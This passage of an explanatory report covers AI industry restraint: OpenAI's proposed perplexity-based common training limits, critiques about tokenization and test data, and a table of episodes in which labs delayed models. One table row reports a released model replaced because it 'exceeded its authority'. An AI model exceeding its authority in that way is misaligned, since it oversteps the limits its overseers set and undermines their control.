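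Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers take the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. This average is the log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports log-perplexities on OpenAI's main test data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

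Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 91 for each. If one company's system splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model scores 0.91 per token. If the other company's system splits it into 130, its model scores 0.70 and seems on the verge of new abilities. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a per-token limit would stop Anthropic first. Measuring per character would solve this problem, but Pachocki acknowledges others. For example, companies use different test data, and a model that reasons at length becomes more capable without any fall in perplexity.

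Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, points out that the proposal names neither a first limit nor a date, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to it. OpenAI published its own measurements, although Pachocki said they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how far AI should surpass people. According to Tech Trenches, they gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Both companies have therefore said publicly that they would accept a common limit, but both are still waiting for someone to set one.

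### What such short episodes can show

If the lead in available models passes from one company to another about once every two months, at random, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will change at least once in any six weeks, even if nobody pauses. Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long, so a company that slipped in the rankings during a pause might well have slipped anyway. A company that kept its rank might have moved further ahead if it hadn't paused.

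Companies also choose when to hold back. They are more likely to delay a model when they have a comfortable lead, when a rival is in trouble or when the model has faults that would annoy customers. These episodes will make restraint look less damaging to a business than it would be for a company that was behind. Restraint can also look more damaging than it is, since a company that stops only after a serious incident may lose customers because of the incident rather than the pause.

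None of the episodes since 2022 shows what happens when one company stops training for a year while its rivals carry on. The ceding-ground argument is strongest in that case, and a few delays of several weeks can't refute it. They do count against the stronger claim that competition makes any restraint impossible, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed valuable models and remained at the frontier. Google's experience with LaMDA shows how quickly a company can give up its restraint once a rival succeeds, but it involved a product with an obvious mass market, and no later episode did.

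Anthropic's delay could still provide better evidence. METR finished measuring the company's pace on 29 October, just before pretraining had been due to start. If METR repeated the measurement in 2027 and could see the dates and compute of each training run, it could estimate how much the delay and the staff transfers had slowed Anthropic. It would need the same access at Google or OpenAI to find out whether either company had sped up in response.

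| Episode | What the company held back | Stated reason | What rivals did | Cost to the company | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA, 2021–2023 | Public access, for 18 months before ChatGPT | Bad answers, reputation | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Lost first place in chatbots | Firm dates, mixed motives |
| First Claude, 2022–2023 | Release, for about a year | Safety research first | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Lost the chance to be first | Anthropic's own account |
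| Open letter, 2023 | Nothing; the letter asked for six months | Time to make AI safer | No leading developer agreed | None | Firm, but no pause to study |
| Mythos, February–June 2026 | General release, for four months | Safeguards against cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 nearly matched its cyber skills by October | One to three months of lead, on a loose reading of Amodei | Anthropic's own account; government also involved |
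| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Stronger safeguards | No clear response | Probably small | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Training of its most capable models, for at most seven and a half weeks | Stronger safeguards | Google and Anthropic released new models | Unclear | OpenAI's account and press reports |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | A release, replaced two and a half to seven weeks later | Model exceeded its authority | Google and Anthropic released new models | No loss of rank on OpenAI's chosen test | Firm release dates, mixed motives |
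| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | A training run, for at least six weeks | Security and alignment | Google kept releasing; OpenAI had proposed common limits | Too early to see | Disclosed in the prospectus, not independently verified |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, from November 2026 | Use of new models in capability research | Time to study each model | No rival has announced the same | Probably a day or two per model | Anthropic's own account |
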